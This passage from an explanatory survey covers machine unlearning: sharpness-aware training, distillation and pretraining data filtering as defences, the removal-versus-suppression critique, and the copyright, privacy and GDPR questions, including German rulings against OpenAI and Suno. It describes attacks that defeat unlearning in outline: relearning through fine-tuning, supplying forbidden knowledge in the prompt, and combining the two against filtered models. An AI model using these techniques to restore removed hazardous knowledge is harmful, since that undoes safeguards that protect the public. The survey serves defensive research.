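Other researchers have had mixed results with SAM. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used the same min-max idea to stop image-captioning models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. With an earlier unlearning method, 41.8% of one model's captions contained such an object, and relearning on 140 examples raised this to 48.9%, almost the rate before unlearning. With the sharpness-aware version, relearning raised the rate only from 34.4% to 34.6%. In a second model, the rate rose from 37.3% to 45.8%, which was still a smaller rise than with the earlier method on that model.

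In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, the benefit of SAM varied widely. Under the mildest relearning attack, one unlearning method's accuracy on forgotten pictures rose by 8.3 points with a form of SAM and 13.1 points without it. For another method, the increases were 8.5 points with it and 8.6 without.

Tests on language models have been less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that SAM reduced recovery slightly but inconsistently, and often made the model less useful. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that on the Harry Potter test, 50 steps of relearning cut NPO+SAM's score on material it was supposed to keep from about 32.8 to 8.7. Both papers promote rival methods and may not have used the best settings for SAM, but the drop suggests that a model with a flat forget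 loss can still easily lose the knowledge it was meant to keep.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried eight values of SAM's ρ. They combined SAM with an unlearning method that makes the model equally unsure of every next word, so they tested SAM without NPO. When they made small models forget Korean, or multiplication and division, SAM's protection weakened markedly under relearning attacks of up to 500 steps. On WMDP, however, SAM balanced forgetting and general ability about as well as their own proposed remedy.

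### Fresh weights and filtered data

That remedy grew out of an experiment relevant to all methods that judge forgetting by a model's outputs. Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they taught both models Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. A second imitator, which differed from the first only in starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

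Lee and colleagues therefore unlearn first and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, which is called distillation. The new network learns the behaviour without most of the hidden ability. To save computation, they can also start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, made by mixing its weights with random noise, and retrain that instead. More noise makes the result more robust, but the damage takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting on the small models, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation.

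That still takes far more computing than fine-tuning, and the result is harder to reproduce on a real model. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and had enough computing power to train on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used. When they shrank the weights by a quarter, the repaired model's MMLU score was 0.49, down from 0.55. When they shrank them by 60%, the setting that had worked well on the small models, the score stayed at 0.25, the level of guessing. They expect a developer with the original data and enough computing power to do better, but they have not shown this.

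Filtering the data before training avoids the need to remove knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In the other, they used a classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

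The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid those safeguards, did not raise the filtered models' scores. Fan, Jia and colleagues had needed only 60 passages to undo most of NPO+SAM's forgetting. The models and tests differ, so these 60 passages cannot be compared exactly with the 300 million tokens, but the two results suggest how much more resistance to expect from a model that never learned the material.

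Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. They blocked this by adding circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles the activations produced by hazardous text. But none of their models, including those with both defences, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

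## Whether removal would be enough for safety and law

Unlearning can at most produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Even that model would be open to the attack that worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, in which the user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Bringing knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already made this argument in general terms in *UnUnlearning*. They set aside requests to delete personal data and consider a developer who wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help build a weapon. Their argument relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to carry out a task described in the prompt with no change to the weights, and on the fact that people can often build forbidden knowledge out of permitted knowledge.

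Their example uses animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and nobody objects to cats, so all the parts of a tiger remain. A user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

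$$M(\hat{X})\approx\hat{M}(\text{prompt}+\hat{X})$$

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one and X̂ is the forbidden material. With the right prompt, the two models give about the same answers.

In a more serious version, a developer retrains a model without any text that uses the word "bomb". A user describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe from its remaining knowledge of chemistry. Since no unlearning method can improve on a model that never trained on the material, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to be unreliable too, because the danger of a question can depend on its context. Training a model to refuse some subjects also has a drawback, since an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

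Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and their animal example favours the attacker because the missing piece fits into one sentence that anyone could write. Instructions for growing a pathogen might fill many pages, and a user who could supply them would need the model less. Removal therefore achieves more when the missing material is hard to find, but less when the model can search for documents itself, since it might find pages that the user could not have supplied.

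Liu and colleagues cite *UnUnlearning* among studies of jailbreaks, which understates its claim. A jailbreak draws out something the weights still contain, so more thorough unlearning should stop it. *UnUnlearning* describes supplying a definition in the prompt, which works even if the weights never contained one. Liu and colleagues do list "in-context extraction" as a weakness that future research must address. But the certificate they hope for would show only that an unlearned model is close to a retrained one, and the retrained model has this weakness too.

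### Removal and suppression as separate goals

Bogen and colleagues extend the criticism to law and policy in a paper published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and in a longer version. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also worked on this paper, so the two critiques are not independent.

Bogen and colleagues reserve the word "removal" for retraining without the data and for methods with a proven relation to retraining. They call all other methods suppression, including fine-tuning that changes the weights, because these methods offer no guarantee about what remains. By this standard, NPO, RMU, the repairs from Liu's group and filters on a chatbot's answers all count as suppression. Liu and colleagues mainly distinguish methods that change the weights from methods that don't.

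Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

- Suppression does not replace removal. If someone never agreed to the use of their data, stopping a chatbot from mentioning them does not undo the training.
- Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.
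- A model is not the same thing as its outputs. A developer may retrain without one person's records, but a user who types in that person's address and other details may still get a revealing guess about their health, based on similar people.
- An output is not the same thing as its use. Details of a single chemical reaction may be harmless in themselves and still be the last thing a poisoner needs.
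- Unlearning has side effects. Suppressing Spiderman may also suppress parodies of Spiderman and other superheroes with similar colours.

The phone number is the weakest of these examples, because no one can tell whose number it is if it appears by chance. But a model can also produce a specific fact it never learned, as the retrained model did with the Polish bus route.

### Copyright in the United States

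US copyright law protects the way a work expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. A copy can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to the original, and courts judge similarity case by case. Some copying is lawful as fair use, for example in parody or criticism. Bogen and colleagues argue that no program can apply these tests comprehensively, so an unlearning method will always forbid some lawful outputs or allow some unlawful ones.

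The image generator CommonCanvas illustrates how removal can do too little. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs in which the character appears. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produced an image that a court might find substantially similar to Disney's character. To prevent this, the developers might have had to leave out these licensed photographs, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

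A filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if it can recognize the character, so its developer will probably have to train it on such pictures. A company could therefore remove Spiderman from its image generator and still have the character in the system's filter.

A company might also try to use unlearning as evidence in court. If an artist sues over an output, the company could retrain its model without the artist's work and show that the new model produces much the same picture. That would suggest independent creation, a defence against infringement claims. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. An artist who shows that the output changed after retraining has a better but still inconclusive argument, since two training runs on the same data can produce different outputs.

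The same problem affects the retrained models that researchers use for comparison. Liu and colleagues, like most of the field, call retraining the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because somebody first has to decide what to leave out of the training data. It is not obvious, for example, whether photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween belong in the forget set. The choice is easy with TOFU's invented authors, but few real requests are as clear.

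### Deletion requests and deleted models

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues consider this unsettled, and they think Article 17 probably doesn't go so far as to require deleting a whole model at one person's request.

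Where the law requires removal, the developer has to find the data first. Someone who wants their pictures out of an image generator may appear alone in some photographs, with relatives in others, and in the background of others. Even a developer that retrains the model has to decide which of these to delete. Retraining is also slow and expensive, while some privacy laws set short deadlines, including California's, which allows a few months at most.

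Suppression may sometimes satisfy the law. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to keep certain results out of its search listings within the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues liken this to filtering a model's answers. The comparison is imperfect, because Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas an AI developer has used the personal data to build its own product.

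Regulators can also demand the destruction of an entire model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Liu and colleagues give the example of a WW International weight-loss app, which the US Federal Trade Commission called to have destroyed because its underlying model contained illegally obtained health information from children. Liu and colleagues describe unlearning as "a viable alternative to complete disgorgement", since it would remove only the effect of the illegal data. Bogen and colleagues see the appeal of a remedy that is cheaper than retraining and less drastic than deletion, but are more cautious about whether it would work. The relearning results support their caution. A regulator might still accept a method that falls short of exact removal, and Bogen and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers.

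Liu and colleagues also ask for regulation of unlearning itself, including rules on consent, data retention and verification. They propose an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", on which a developer would record the parties involved, the data it meant to remove, the details of the method and the test results. An inspector could use the card to decide what to check, but the card could not prove that the data was gone. They also describe "data forging", in which a dishonest developer identifies other training data that would have led to nearly the same weights and claims to have used that instead. Researchers are still studying how well such forgeries withstand scrutiny.

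### Dual-use chemistry

Bogen and colleagues cite *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* among works claiming that unlearning could remove unsafe abilities from a model. The description is fair, since Liu and colleagues suggest using unlearning to make models forget instructions for building chemical and biological weapons. But the same citation includes work by Lynch and colleagues, who found that the Harry Potter model had kept much of what it was supposed to forget. Researchers can think unlearning might make models safer without believing that current methods do so.

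Some information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is dangerous enough by itself that a developer can reasonably leave it out of the training data. Dangerous chemistry is harder to separate from useful chemistry, because someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high school curriculum, and a model without that curriculum would be of little use to students.

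The danger also depends on what the user already knows. One user may have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need help only with the details, while another may be missing just one reaction. Bogen and colleagues also consider a system that suggests molecules for new drugs. It is meant to make drug discovery easier, but it cannot establish whether a molecule is safe for people, so drug companies run laboratory experiments and trials.

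These examples show that unlearning cannot guarantee safety, though Bogen and colleagues accept that it can make some unsafe outputs less likely. A novice who has to find the missing information elsewhere has a harder task than one who can get a complete procedure from a chatbot. WMDP does little to measure that difference, because its multiple-choice questions do not test what a model can work out from information that a user provides.

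### German rulings on what the weights contain

Bogen and colleagues discuss US copyright but leave open whether a model's weights can themselves be an unlawful copy. A Munich court has since ruled on this question twice under German law, both times in favour of GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers.

The first ruling, in November 2025, concerned song lyrics in OpenAI's models. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court held that memorising the lyrics in a model was reproduction under copyright law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. It made no difference that the models held the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text.

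In LG München I (2026), the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about the music of six songs, including "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions about melody or rhythm, and Suno generated recognizable versions. They entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit.

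Suno argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, but the judges found that the model contained these songs. They defined memorisation as taking over at least part of a work's content, not just patterns and correlations, and did not require an exact copy. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail.

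Neither ruling is final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted in August that the OpenAI case was under appeal, and SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) described the Suno judgment as a first-instance decision that was not yet binding. According to The Freelance, the Suno ruling also directly contradicts a British court's decision in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

If the German rulings stand, suppression alone may not be enough in Germany. The LG München I order forbids Suno to store the songs there "in the form of parameters", and it deals with infringing outputs separately. Suno said it had introduced filters to block copyrighted lyrics in prompts. GEMA replied that such measures only stop a model from reproducing its training data and do nothing about memorisation. The wording of the order supports GEMA, since a filter leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning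 that only makes a song less likely to come out could fail for the same reason.

A rights holder would still have to prove that the model contained the song. The judges in the Suno case inferred this from the model's responses to simple prompts, which would be difficult with a model that no longer produces the song. They also mentioned tests of how confidently a model predicts a work. If the song reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated material, that might also be evidence, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

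The judges relied partly on research by A. Feder Cooper, a lead author of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Cooper has criticized unlearning as a legal remedy, but this research contributed to a ruling that makes removal from the weights more important. The rulings concern copyright and do not settle whether weights also contain personal data.

### The dispute over filters

Liu and these critics agree that the boundaries of a concept are hard to draw, that unlearning can damage knowledge it was supposed to leave alone, and that common tests are too weak. Bogen and colleagues cite Liu's paper when they discuss side effects.

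Liu and colleagues distrust filters. Bogen and colleagues agree that filters are imperfect, but argue that many people who ask for unlearning mainly care about what a system produces. They therefore suggest that researchers who want to influence policy focus more on controlling outputs.

Filtering the output is often sensible for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. A publisher that wants the chatbot to stop reproducing its articles may be content with a good filter, whatever the weights contain. A filter does little for someone who objects to their data being used at all, and the Munich rulings suggest that some publishers may also be able to demand more than a filter.

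Since neither removal nor suppression is perfect, Bogen and colleagues advise judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts. They might expect a company to remove specific training data and suppress related outputs, but not impose massive fines if the model still produces something similar. They could judge suppression by how hard it is for testers to extract the information. Jailbreaks and relearning attacks would help measure how much protection a company had achieved, and a single successful attack would not automatically mean that the company had broken the law.

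Bogen and colleagues also warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare it to a personal computer, which would lose much of its flexibility if nobody could ever use it for harm. They add that unlearning methods are unlikely to improve significantly soon. This forecast does not follow from the five mismatches, which would remain even if the methods became much better.

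The case for filters is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, because anyone can then run the model without the developer's filter. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies building on such a model have to add their own controls, and someone with harmful intentions can leave them out. For these models, Liu's emphasis on changing the weights makes more sense. But anyone with the weights can also fine-tune them, and the repairs from Liu's group resist fine-tuning only for a while.
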